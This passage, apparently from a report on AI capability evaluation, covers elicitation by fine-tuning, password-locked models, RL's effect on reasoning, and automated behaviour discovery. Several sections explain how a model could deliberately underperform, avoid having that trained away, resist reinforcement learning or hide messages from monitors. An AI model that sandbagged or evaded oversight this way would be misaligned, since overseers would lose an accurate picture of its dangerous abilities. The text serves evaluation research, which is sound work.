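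Ruiloba Portilla found plateaus in every period of model releases, but on some benchmarks newer models could use more tokens before reaching one. A token budget large enough for one generation of models may therefore be too small for the next. Attackers may also get past the plateau with the same model if they use a better scaffold than the tester did, or if they can check their answers when the tester's model could not.

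## Fine-tuning as a way to reveal hidden capabilities

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, unlike better prompts or repeated sampling. A tester who has the weights, or who can pay for a service that trains the model, can train it on the task and see how well it does afterwards. A high score after fine-tuning is harder to interpret than a high score after a better prompt, because the training may teach an ability as well as reveal one.

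### Learning from demonstrations and from scores

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on demonstrations, which are tasks paired with good answers. A language model writes one token at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. For each token in a demonstration, the training program looks up the probability $p$ that the model gave to that token. It then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the *loss*, $-\log_2 p$, which is 3.3 bits when $p$ is 10% and 0.15 bits when $p$ is 90%. After enough of these adjustments, the model tends to answer new tasks in the same way as the demonstrations.

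Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score answers. The model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This suits tasks that are easier to check than to do. But training can't reinforce good answers if the model never produces any.

### Password-locked models

To test these methods on abilities known to be both present and hidden, Greenblatt and colleagues used their password-locked models.

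They began with a strong model and a much weaker one, and trained the weaker one to imitate the strong one's answers so that it would at least attempt the tasks. They then trained the model to be locked on two kinds of example for each problem $x$:

$$(x,\ \text{weak answer}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad (\text{password} + x + \text{password},\ \text{strong answer}).$$

Without the password, the locked model imitated the weak model. The password was an innocuous sentence stating that the problem was special. In 80% of the examples with weak answers, the prompt contained a wrong password, such as a chess opening or a remark about swordfish, so the model had to learn to respond only to the right one.

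The main experiments covered four tasks. The ceiling in this table is the locked model's own score with the password.

| Task | Problems | Result of fine-tuning on good demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | Close to the ceiling after very few |
| Competition maths | 12,500 | Close to the ceiling after very few |
| Explaining a bug in code | 3,726 | Fast improvement, but well short of the ceiling |
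| Multiple-choice questions | 15,439 | Close to the ceiling after a few hundred |

On the three tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that multiple choice needed more demonstrations because each example contains less information and is easier to memorise. One letter out of four carries at most two bits, while a whole program shows the model what kind of answer the tester wants.

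The locked model probably fell short at explaining bugs because the strong model had learned that task by reinforcement learning, and its explanations had become better than the reference explanations used as demonstrations. When Greenblatt and colleagues used the strong model's own answers as demonstrations, the locked model came very close to the ceiling on every task, but a tester looking for an unknown ability wouldn't have those answers.

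Poor demonstrations recovered less of the locked models' ability. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained the models on answers from Llama 7B, which is middling at these tasks. The locked models became better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their ceilings, and adding more demonstrations of this quality didn't close the gap. The researchers point out that this weakens the conclusions from some real safety tests. For example, Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and this training may not have brought out everything the newer model could do.

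Demonstrations from one part of the maths set also unlocked the rest of it, and training on maths could unlock coding or the reverse. Unlocking spread between subjects even when each had its own password, although the separate locks were weaker to begin with.

### Unlocking a model with scores alone

Greenblatt and colleagues then stopped using demonstrations and trained the model using only whether each answer was right. In one of their methods, expert iteration, they had the model answer 640 problems, fine-tuned it on the best 64 answers and repeated the process 50 times.

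Suppose the model starts out right 1% of the time. The first round of 640 problems yields about six correct answers, and the program fills the other 58 places in the batch at random from the wrong ones, so about 10% of the batch is correct. If the model imitated this batch perfectly, it would be right 10% of the time in the next round. That would give about 64 correct answers, enough to fill the batch. A model that was right only 0.01% of the time would have a 94% chance of getting every problem wrong in the first round.

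In the experiments, reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden performance on writing code and explaining bugs. It did worse on maths when the locked model had learned to imitate Pythia-1B, which is so bad at maths that the locked model rarely produced a correct solution to reinforce. Fine-tuning first on a few demonstrations of middling quality often helped, because it gave the model some successes to reinforce.

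Hidden abilities that arise naturally may be harder to recover than the ones Greenblatt and colleagues hid. They specially trained their strong models on each task, which may have made the skill easier to recover. They also added most of the locks by fine-tuning, which may change a model only superficially. To check this, they trained very small models from scratch on a toy task, with the lock in place from the start. These took two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models locked afterwards, though still not many.

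*The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 ICML paper, tested a tougher lock based on circuit-breaking, which disrupts the model's internal activations when the password is missing. The original method instead taught the model to copy weak answers. On multiple-choice questions, prompting could bring out the hidden ability with either kind of lock. Activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the model's internal activations while it runs, failed to do so. On a coding task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability that circuit-breaking had hidden.

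The difference between the tasks is plausible, since a model only has to pick the right letter to answer a multiple-choice question, while a program has to be correct throughout. A tester who tried only prompts could have found the hidden knowledge on the multiple-choice test and wrongly concluded that the model couldn't code. The paper recommends fine-tuning where possible and suggests that combining methods helps.

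### Using a failed attempt to set an upper limit

A developer who wants to show that a model *lacks* a dangerous ability has to argue from failure. It fine-tunes the model on some tasks (the training set), measures it on others (the test set), and treats the result as roughly the most the model could do in use. Redwood Research sets out what this argument assumes about any underperformance, deliberate or not:

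- If the model underperforms on the test set, it also underperforms on the training set.
- Underperformance on the training set leads to a higher loss or a lower score.
- Training removes underperformance that it penalises in this way, on both sets.

If all three assumptions hold, a model that could have done well on the test set will do well after training.

Splitting the tasks randomly between the training and test sets supports the assumption that the same underperformance affects both, but only if there are enough tasks. Redwood Research imagines a developer with ten dangerous tasks, five in each set, and a model that underperforms only on a task about colluding with other AI systems. That task has an even chance of landing in the test set, in which case the model is never trained on it. If the model underperformed on three of the ten tasks, the chance of all three landing in the test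 set would be only one in twelve.

A model that held back on many tasks would therefore risk having the behaviour trained away, and one that held back on a few might show suspicious gaps in its abilities. But testers can spot a gap only if they know roughly how well the model should do. For an unfamiliar skill, such as manipulating its own internal activations to fool a monitor, nobody knows what score to expect.

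Developers may also deliberately make the training tasks different from the test tasks, because training on the exact task of interest could teach the model to do it. Redwood Research gives the example of behaving harmfully only when the year 2024 appears in a prompt. Even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, could probably learn this, so a model that passes after such training may not have had the skill before. Making the training tasks less like the test tasks reduces this danger but makes it easier for a model to underperform on the test tasks alone.

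### Strategies no human would demonstrate

The assumption that training penalises underperformance fails if the demonstrations are worse than what the model could do on its own. This can happen well before a model surpasses humans overall, because its best strategy may be one that no human would use.

Suppose a model solves programming problems best by writing fifty rough programs and running them all, while the human demonstrators each write one careful program. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to write one careful program, which it may do badly. Its loss falls as it learns to imitate the humans, but it solves fewer problems. The tester would then report a lower ability than the model had before training. More demonstrations of the same kind would only make the model better at the less effective strategy.

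Reinforcement learning avoids this problem if it finds the better strategy. In the arcade game Q*bert, the algorithm Canonical ES found a bug that let it score highly without the skills an expert player relies on. Such a result justifies the claim that a system can get a high score, which is what matters to someone worried about harm, but not the claim that it can play the game as people do.

Reinforcement learning may also miss the best strategy when there are too many to try. Redwood Research gives the example of hiding messages in ordinary text, which can be done in many ways. A model may be much better at some than others, and people may not be able to guess which. Human graders can also fail to recognise a better answer, in which case training may teach the model to exploit their mistakes. For now, graders can partly make up for this by taking longer, such as spending a week checking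 something an AI agent produced in five minutes.

### When training leaves the problem in place

Training can penalise underperformance without removing it. Human demonstrations are expensive, and a handful may not be enough. Rare failures are also easy to miss. If a model underperforms on one training task in a thousand, fixing that task lowers the average loss by only a thousandth of the drop in the task's own loss. A developer might ignore such a small difference in a coding assistant, but not if a single success at a dangerous task would be enough to cause harm.

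Some abilities may not come from training on similar tasks. For example, a future model might learn from its own experience over a month of work because its way of learning over days happens to work over a month too. According to Redwood Research, developers might have no workable way to train such a model on month-long tasks, and so might be unable to bring out the ability if the model underperformed.

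The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger's main reason for thinking supervised fine-tuning might fail is gradient hacking, in which a model strategically interferes with its own training. Redwood Research thinks gradient hacking would take very advanced abilities and worries more about "boring failures", such as a model imitating humans when another strategy would work better. A model could interfere with reinforcement learning more simply, by never trying the strategies that would earn a reward. Redwood Research and Hubinger agree that people could often counter this by telling the model which strategy to try. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) studies models that resist reinforcement learning in this way.

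Redwood Research concludes that how well elicitation works is an empirical question, and recommends stress tests like the password experiments. But the models in those experiments were built to underperform, and natural underperformance may work differently. A stress test also requires knowing the model's full ability. Greenblatt and colleagues could measure how much ability they had recovered because they had the password, but nobody can measure this for an ability that no one has yet elicited.

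### Telling a revealed skill from a taught one

Comparing scores before and after fine-tuning doesn't show whether the training revealed a skill or taught it, and neither does knowing the type of training. Li and Liu point out that good demonstrations can pass on behaviour that a model would never have produced by itself, while reinforcement learning may only make existing behaviour more frequent.

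One control is to fine-tune on very few examples. A single solved programming problem can't teach a model to program, so if training on it raises the score on hundreds of other problems, most of the skill must already have been there. The other problems have to be held out from training, or the model might have memorised the answers. Greenblatt and colleagues used separate problems for locking, unlocking and testing. Even with held-out problems, fine-tuning could still have taught the model a rule that is simple enough to learn from a few examples, as with the year 2024.

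Another control is to give a weaker model the same training. If its score rises just as much, the examples are probably teaching the skill. The password experiments allow a similar comparison, because Greenblatt and colleagues had trained their weak coding model on the strong model's answers to a tenth of the problems, or about 380. It still coded much worse than the strong model, while the locked model often needed only one demonstration. The comparison is imperfect because a larger model may also learn new skills from fewer examples. A model of the same size that lacked the skill would be a better control, but testers rarely have one.

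Greenblatt and colleagues also fine-tuned the locked models on the *weak* model's answers, which should have taught them nothing useful, but performance improved slightly on two of the four tasks. So some of the gain from good demonstrations may come from fine-tuning itself disrupting the lock, regardless of what the demonstrations contain. This effect can explain little of the main result, because it was small and was strongest after four times as many passes through the data as in the main experiments.

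A tester can also limit how many of the model's weights the training may change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, found that adjusting only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights could recover up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fine-tuned one. At 16 bits each, 100 weights can store only 200 bytes, about as much as two sentences of text. That is enough to change how a model uses what it knows, but leaves very little room to store a complicated new skill.

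### Measuring how much a model learned

Donoway and colleagues propose measuring the information that a model takes from its training examples and can use on new ones. They call this quantity *excess description length*, or EDL. Let $\ell_i$ be the model's loss on example $i$ just before it trains on that example, and let $L$ be the finished model's average loss on fresh examples. With $n$ training examples,

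$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\ell_i - L).$$

On a test with four options per question, a model with no idea of the answer gives each option a probability of 25%, for a loss of 2 bits. Two models might both start at this loss and end up at 0.1 bits on fresh questions after training. One gets there after a single example, so its EDL is 1.9 bits. The other improves steadily over 1,000 examples and is on average 0.95 bits above its final loss, so its EDL is 950 bits. The two models' scores match both before and after training, but the second model had about 500 times as much to learn.

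A single example can have a large effect because it may show the model which of its existing abilities to use. Donoway and colleagues point out that "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all correct responses to "What is 2 + 2?" The model can already add, so one demonstration is enough to show which kind of response the tester wants.

Teaching a model a new skill takes longer when the skill has many separate parts. If a task depends on 50 unrelated facts and each example contains one at random, the model needs about 225 examples on average to see them all. In Donoway and colleagues' simplified account, the information gained per example rises as the model nears full coverage and then falls, whereas a skill the model already has appears almost at once.

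EDL depends on the training method as well as the model, so comparisons should keep the method fixed. Learning the format of an answer can also look like learning the skill. A model that has to begin every reply with "The answer is" will learn the phrase quickly, and its loss will drop even if its answers are no better. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the tokens that contain the answer.

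Their examples were illustrations rather than experiments on language models. *Bits That Count*, a paper from ICML 2026, reports experiments in which revealing a capability and teaching one produced different EDL patterns. In many cases, a few bits from a single example unlocked a large fraction of a model's best performance.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Developers train most reasoning models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. This training raises scores a great deal, but researchers disagree about whether it teaches models new skills or makes them use existing ones more reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started the current dispute with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which compared trained models with their base models (the same models before this training) at up to 1,024 attempts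 per problem.

With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better. As the number of attempts grew, the base models overtook them in maths, coding and problems with images. On the Minerva maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. The base models could solve nearly all the problems that the trained models could.

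Suppose that, in a set of 100 problems, a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of 80 on any attempt and never solves the other 20. On average it solves 4% of the set with one attempt, but almost exactly 80% with 256. Training might produce a model that always solves 50 of those 80 problems and never solves the other 50 in the set. That model scores 50% with one attempt, up from 4%, but still scores 50% with 256.

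Lucky guesses could also explain successes after hundreds of attempts, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind some of them. Among the hardest school maths problems that the base model had solved, 24 of 25 had at least one correct solution with valid reasoning. Guessing can't easily explain the coding results either, because a program has to pass every test in a set.

The paper contrasts reinforcement learning with distillation, which is supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's worked solutions. A distilled model beat its base model however many attempts each was given, so training on those solutions had apparently taught it something new.

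### Gains hidden by losses

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that trained models tend to lose at large numbers of attempts, but argue that this doesn't mean they have learned nothing new. Training typically gives a model eight attempts at each problem. If one of the eight is correct, its success rate is perhaps 1 in 8, and its chance of solving the problem within 256 attempts is already

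$$1 - (7/8)^{256} \approx 1.$$

More training on that problem can't raise this number, but it can make the model's answers less varied and so reduce its chances on other problems. In one experiment, going from 5 to 20 passes through the training data raised the average score on a single attempt only slightly, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

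Chen and colleagues then followed the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but more of the other problems stopped being solvable, so the total number of solvable problems fell. Some of the new successes may come from skills the base model already had but rarely showed, because a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

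Chen and colleagues also trained a model only on the problems it had failed in all eight attempts, which raised its score at 256 attempts above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. With no correct answers to reward, this training works by making the wrong ones less likely. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that problems with no correct attempts give standard training nothing to learn from. Both can be right because many standard methods compare each answer with the others in its group, so the model learns nothing when all eight are equally wrong. Chen and colleagues changed the calculation so that such a group still affected training.

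The largest gain from their full method at 256 attempts was on the 2025 AIME, from 53.3% to 63.3%. That exam has only 30 problems, so the gain is three more problems solved. On the other three benchmarks, the method matched the base model or beat it by less than half a percentage point.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) offers an explanation for the losses. If a model only rarely uses the approach that solves a problem, a small group of attempts may not include it, and training may commit the model to a more common wrong approach before the right one appears. If this explanation is right, the losses should be concentrated among problems the base model solves only occasionally.

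### What the trained models do differently

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compares 20 trained models with the models they started from and distinguishes three ways a score can rise. The trained model may finish within its token budget more often, be right more often when it finishes, or solve problems that its base model can't. To measure the last, Yang counted the problems that the trained model solved but the base model got wrong on all eight attempts, having finished each one, then subtracted the same count with the two models swapped.

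At budgets of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change came from finishing within the budget. On one group of problems where the trained models did better at 4,000 tokens, they scored 68% at that budget and the base models scored 44%. The base models scored 80% with 64,000 tokens, so they could do these problems but needed more tokens.

Problems that only the trained models could solve added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four test sets. Even that may be too high, because a base model with a 10% chance of solving a problem fails eight times in a row 43% of the time. Yang checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and only five (3.5%) held up after more sampling or a reading of the solutions.

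Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, had a base model write solutions to 120 AIME problems, but used the trained version's preferred next token whenever it differed from the base model's. This replaced about 4% of tokens and raised the base model's score from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%.

Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, raised its score to 13.2%. This part of the gain looks like pure elicitation, since the word contains no mathematics. The later tokens are harder to interpret. The base model wrote 96% of the text, so it could carry out most of the steps. But when Zhang and colleagues kept the same opening and used the base model's own token wherever the two models' choices differed, the score was only 14.7%. The trained model chose better directions at a few points, and someone could reasonably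 call that a new skill.

Studies of models' internal workings also reach different conclusions. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed which answers a model tended to give without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal features that had no measurable link to reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end, and interpreted them as evidence of new reasoning behaviour. These findings could both be true, since training could change some kinds of representation and not others. Neither study measures whether training lets the model solve problems it previously couldn't.

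Part of the dispute is about how rare a success can be before a skill counts as absent. A base model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts would fail all 256 attempts in Chen and colleagues' test 97% of the time. If training then made the model succeed every time, Chen and colleagues would count the ability as new, while someone who had sampled the base model 50,000 times would say that training had revealed an existing one. Li and Liu therefore insist on stating a budget. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, calls the debate unresolved and suggests that the answer depends on how close the base model already is to solving the task.

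The evidence so far suggests that this kind of training mostly makes existing skills more reliable, with a small and uncertain contribution from new ones. Most of this evidence comes from maths, however, and the models that Yue, Chen, Yang, Zhang and their colleagues studied had at most 32 billion weights. Longer training may do more, and Yang cites an earlier study in which prolonged training expanded the set of problems a model could solve.

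Fine-tuning can lose capabilities as well as reveal them, and a tester needs to know about both. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, one standard form of reinforcement learning improved the score with one attempt but cut the share of olympiad problems solved within 256 attempts from 78.5% to 68.7%. Someone with the base model, many attempts and a way to check the answers could therefore solve problems that the trained model misses. If users can get the base model, from the developer or elsewhere, testing only the trained model would underestimate what they can do.

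## Searching for tasks and behaviours nobody listed

Better prompts, repeated attempts and fine-tuning can all raise a model's score on a task, but a tester has to choose the task first. Open-ended testing looks for abilities and behaviours that nobody thought to ask about, without a fixed list of tasks. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers also calls for it. For years people did this by hand, trying odd requests on each new model and sharing what they found, as Sharif Shameem did with GPT-3. Researchers have since automated part of the work by having one AI model invent tasks or situations for another.

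### Automated Capability Discovery

*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, by Lu, Hu and Clune, describes a program in which a "scientist" model invents tasks for a "subject" model. The same model can play both roles. The scientist writes each task family as a short piece of Python code containing instructions for the subject, a scoring rule and two tasks. In the simplest family, the subject has to repeat a phrase such as "Hello, world!" and the rule checks for an exact match. For tasks that are hard to score this way, such as writing a short story, the rule uses a judge model based on GPT-4o to decide whether the reply is good enough.

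Each round of the search has five steps:

1. The program shows the scientist an earlier family that the subject could do, along with summaries of others. It takes these from an archive that starts with a few trivial families.
2. The scientist writes a new family. Its prompt asks for tasks that might reveal surprising abilities or failures.
3. The program tries the draft on the subject. The scientist then fixes mistakes and adjusts the difficulty, with up to five revisions.
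4. The program finds the five most similar families in the archive and asks GPT-4o whether the new one is "interestingly new". If the answer is no, the program discards it.
5. The subject attempts the tasks several times and passes if it succeeds at least 60% of the time. The family joins the archive as a capability or a failure.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was both scientist and subject. After 5,000 rounds, the archive held 1,330 new families, which a clustering program sorted into 25 groups, such as poetry, music and code. The search cost $450, or about 34 cents per accepted family. GPT-4o passed about 89% of the families according to the automatic scoring. It passed all of those on legal texts and recipes, but only 55% of those on advanced maths. It also failed some very easy tasks. When told to start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4, it answered 10 instead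 of 12.

Lu, Hu and Clune then surveyed people who had used language models. The respondents considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid, and their judgements of whether GPT-4o had succeeded agreed with those of the automatic judge at an F1 of 0.86. F1 combines the share of judge-approved answers that people also approved with the share of people-approved answers that the judge also approved. A judge that is too lenient can still get a high F1. If people approved 80% of the answers, for example, a judge that approved everything would have an ordinary F1 of 0.89. Lu, Hu and Clune call their F1 graphs "class-balanced", which suggests that their calculation guarded against this.

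The judge model and the respondents agreed less often on tasks that the respondents rated very difficult. The success rate according to the judge hardly changed with difficulty, while the rate according to the respondents fell steeply. The judge may therefore have passed many wrong answers to hard questions. But the respondents could also have been wrong, since they earned 25 cents a task and averaged $15.79 an hour, so they spent under a minute on each task on average. Neither they nor the judge could reliably mark a difficult proof in that time, so the survey supports the scores on easy tasks much better than those on hard ones.

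### Later systems for inventing tasks

Choosing each test based on earlier results can get more from a fixed testing budget. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2025) uses a "scientist" model to break a subject area into a hierarchy of capabilities and write tasks for them. The method then estimates from the results so far how the tested model would do on untested capabilities, and picks the next test accordingly. Because a person chooses the subject area, this is less open-ended than Lu, Hu and Clune's search. The paper lists its reliance on one scientist model to write, verify and score the tasks as a limitation, and suggests using a panel of different models.

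*ProbeLLM* (2026) searches for failure modes, which are failures that recur across related inputs. For example, a model might fail whenever a problem has three operations in a row, which gives a developer a weakness to investigate. *ProbeLLM* also criticises automated methods that rely on unvalidated test cases written by a model, because an error in the answer key can look like a newly discovered failure.

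*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, AC/DC, that changes the models along with the tasks. It creates new models by mixing the weights of existing ones. A scientist model makes a task harder or easier, or writes a new variant, depending on how many of the current models can solve it. The system keeps models that do well on different tasks from one another, so it ends up with a group of specialists.

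AC/DC was built to produce better models, but its results are also relevant to testing. Dai and colleagues measure *coverage*, the share of questions that at least one model in a group answers correctly. On average across four families of models, a group of eight smaller models had 10.2% more coverage than a single larger model, but the larger model got only one attempt at each question while the group got eight. When an ordinary model of the same size as those in the group also got eight attempts, the group's advantage over it was only 2.0%, and most of that came from one family. As with pass@k, someone using the group would also need a way to pick out the correct answer from the eight attempts.

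AC/DC removes any task that none of its models can solve. This filters out tasks with a broken scoring rule or a wrong answer, but also sound tasks that are slightly too hard. A tester should save the sound ones for the next generation of models, because a first success on one of them would reveal a new ability.

### Telling a searcher which behaviour to look for

Other tools search for behaviours, such as lying or flattering the user, and mostly measure propensity rather than capability. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained "investigator" models to write prompts that make a target model behave in a specified way. They specified the behaviour as either an exact string of text or a description, such as a reply that makes the common mistake of saying veins look blue because their blood is deoxygenated. A verifier model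 estimated the probability that the target's reply fit the description.

It is hard to find a prompt that produces a particular reply, but easy to run a model on a prompt and record its reply. Li and colleagues therefore collected the target model's replies to many ordinary prompts and trained an investigator model to infer each prompt from its reply. They then trained the investigator further, rewarding it for prompts that made a specified reply more likely.

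The investigator then tended to settle on one trick, such as asking the target to repeat the wanted text. To find others, Li and colleagues repeated the training with a penalty for prompts like those from earlier rounds. Later investigators learned to start with a topic or a summary that led naturally to the wanted text. The researchers had specified the result, and the search found ways to produce it that they hadn't written down.

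They also took a list of unusual behaviours from a psychology manual, and their investigators succeeded more than 80% of the time. A borrowed list can include behaviours that one research team wouldn't think of, but a manual about people probably leaves out problems that only language models have.

An investigator searching for a very rare behaviour has almost nothing to learn from. If one reply in a million shows the behaviour, nearly every prompt earns no reward, even if some prompts are much closer to working than others. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a speaker from Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, describes a partial solution. It uses replies proposed by a second model to calculate a lower limit on how likely the behaviour is. This limit rises smoothly as prompts improve, so the investigator can learn before it fully succeeds.

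### A catalogue of strange replies

Transluce has since used automated search to build *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), a public catalogue of more than 1,300 patterns of behaviour in six models whose weights anyone can download. The patterns range from making up a user's name to encouraging self-harm. One search method used the model's internal workings to gradually change prompts towards a behaviour, and another generated a huge number of prompts and tested them all. The researchers sampled many more replies for each pattern to estimate how common it was. Some behaviours appeared in 1% of replies to the relevant prompts, and others appeared consistently.

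A judge model scored each reply by answering yes-or-no questions. The search often found gaps in these questions. An early version for self-harm, for instance, counted advice to put ice on the skin as an example of the behaviour. People then labelled examples by hand, and a language model revised the questions until the verdicts matched the human labels. The judge, Gemma 4 31B, was also one of the six models under test, so it scored its own replies and may have failed to detect some behaviours that it also produces.

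In one entry, DeepSeek-V4-Flash replied in Russian to an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat. Chowdhury and colleagues don't know why. The behaviour falls outside the five kinds of problem they target, which include harmful advice and misinformation, although they could still have written a rubric for it. A benchmark on moral reasoning would miss it, because a grader who read Russian might simply mark the argument as correct.

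### Petri explores and Bloom measures

Anthropic's *Petri* explores situations that a researcher describes in ordinary language. An "auditor" model talks to the model being tested, playing the user and simulating the surroundings, and can go back a few steps to try something else. A judge model scores the transcripts on several safety-related qualities, and researchers read those with the most worrying scores. In a first trial on 14 models with 111 sets of instructions, Petri brought out deception, attempts to undermine oversight, whistleblowing and help with misuse. Anthropic says Petri has been part of its assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

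The auditor adapts to the replies it gets, so a conversation can go in a direction the researcher did not expect. But the judge scores only the qualities on its list. A behaviour that doesn't count as deceptive, harmful or anything else listed will get low scores, and researchers who read only the highest-scoring transcripts won't see it. Reading a few transcripts at random would help.

Once researchers have noticed a behaviour, they can use *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) to find out how common it is. They describe the behaviour and, if possible, provide examples. One model then writes scenarios that might bring it out, another acts them out with the target model, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more.

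To check the judge, Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand. Claude Opus 4.1's ranking had a correlation of 0.86 with theirs, the highest of the 11 models they tried. They had refined the judge's instructions partly by studying that model's mistakes, so the model might do worse on a behaviour they hadn't worked on.

They also instructed Claude models to adopt ten odd habits and tested whether Bloom could tell these versions from the ordinary ones. It could for nine habits but not for the tenth, self-promotion. The transcripts showed that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the version told to do so. Bloom had therefore measured the habit well enough, and the comparison revealed a tendency that the ordinary model had without being instructed.

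In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) search for categories of user requests, instead of single prompts, that make a model break its character specification, a document describing how the model should behave. A single strange prompt may fool a model but never occur in real use. A category is more useful if it is broad enough that real users will send such requests and narrow enough that the model reliably fails on them.

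Researchers can't easily tell what any of these searches missed, because nobody has a complete list of an ordinary model's behaviours. *AuditBench* (2026) avoids this problem by using models in which researchers have hidden known behaviours. An investigator agent examines each model 16 times with each set of tools, and the researchers count how often it identifies the hidden behaviour. Its success rate on behaviours that people thought of and planted may still be a poor guide to how well it would find behaviours that arose by themselves.

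### Estimating the share still unseen

Ecologists have a similar problem when they want to know how many species they have missed. One solution goes back to Alan Turing's codebreaking in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. If a sample contains $n$ independent draws, and $f_1$ types appear in it exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate is

$$P(\text{the next draw is of a new type}) \approx \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

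The reason is that independent draws have no special order, so any of them could have come last. A draw that came last would have been new only if its type appears nowhere else in the sample, which is true of $f_1$ of the $n$ draws.

Suppose a tester reads 1,000 conversations, drawn at random from a model's ordinary use, and labels each by the oddest thing the model did. Most get the label "nothing odd", some labels appear several times, and 12 appear exactly once. The chance that the next conversation shows a new kind of oddity is then about

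$$\frac{12}{1{,}000} = 1.2\%.$$

If another eight labels appear exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.2% to 2.2%. At the central estimate, about 12,000 in a million conversations would contain something that was not in the tester's sample.

The estimate doesn't give the number of missing types or measure how harmful they are. Those 12,000 conversations could come from a dozen behaviours that each occur once in 1,000 conversations, or from thousands of much rarer ones. The estimate also depends on how the tester labels behaviours. A tester who counts replies in Russian and replies in Polish as separate types will tend to have more types that appear once than a tester who labels both "wrong language".

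Marcel Böhme applied this idea to software in 2018, in *STADS: Software Testing as Species Discovery*. Programmers often test software by fuzzing, or running it on huge numbers of randomly generated inputs. Böhme treated each input as a draw and the parts of the program it reached as species. If, after a million independent inputs, 50 parts of the program have each been reached by only one input, then the next input should reach about 50/1,000,000, or 0.00005, new parts on average. The chance that it reaches any new part can't be higher than that average. If every bug counts as a species too, the same figure is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes a bug nobody has seen.

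Testers using a fuzzer can stop when the estimate is low enough, because more inputs of the same kind are unlikely to be worth running. Dijkstra's black-box tester had no such reason to stop. The estimate doesn't cover inputs the generator can't produce. Many fuzzers also build new inputs by altering earlier ones that reached new code, so their inputs aren't independent and the simple formula can be misleading.

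### Why a 20% rate of new tasks is not such an estimate

After 5,000 rounds, about 20% of GPT-4o's proposals still passed the novelty filter. Lu, Hu and Clune infer that the search had not found all of GPT-4o's capabilities. They are probably right, but the 20% is not a Good–Turing estimate and does not show that a fifth of the capabilities were still missing.

Before each proposal, the scientist model saw earlier tasks and was asked for something different, so the proposals were not independent draws. The model might keep finding new tasks at a steady rate for a long time, but that rate would reflect its skill and the request as well as how many tasks remained to be found.

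"New" also had no fixed meaning. Good–Turing needs a rule that sorts every draw into a type, but GPT-4o only compared each proposal with its five nearest neighbours. GPT-4o's instructions let it count a family as new because of how difficult the family was or whether the subject succeeded. The 25 clusters wouldn't work as types either, because the clustering program required at least 16 tasks in each. No cluster could have appeared only once, so the estimate would be zero whatever the search had missed.

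A new task need not involve a new ability. A scientist model that combined 50 topics with 40 kinds of writing could produce 2,000 families of tasks, from a poem about volcanoes to a contract about bees. Many would depend on the same skill of writing a short text to order, so the model could keep producing new tasks long after it had stopped finding new abilities. Its proposals may also become repetitive while some abilities remain undiscovered, because it never proposes the kinds of task that would reveal them.

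Researchers could properly estimate how likely this scientist's next proposal is to be of a new type if they asked for every proposal with the same prompt, hid the archive, and sorted the results by a fixed rule. The estimate would help them decide when to stop or switch to another scientist, but it wouldn't measure the share of the subject's abilities that remained undiscovered.

### Forecasting a rare behaviour from a small test

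Sometimes testers know which behaviour they fear but have never seen it. The rule of three can then only put an upper limit on its rate, because each test prompt shows only whether the behaviour occurred. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each prompt by measuring its *elicitation probability*, the probability that the model's reply to it will show the behaviour. This measure distinguishes a prompt that would produce an unsafe reply once in 100 tries from one that would do so once in a billion, even though both may get a safe reply when tested once.

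The highest of these probabilities matter most, and they tend to grow in a regular way as the number of prompts increases. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that, for large $n$,
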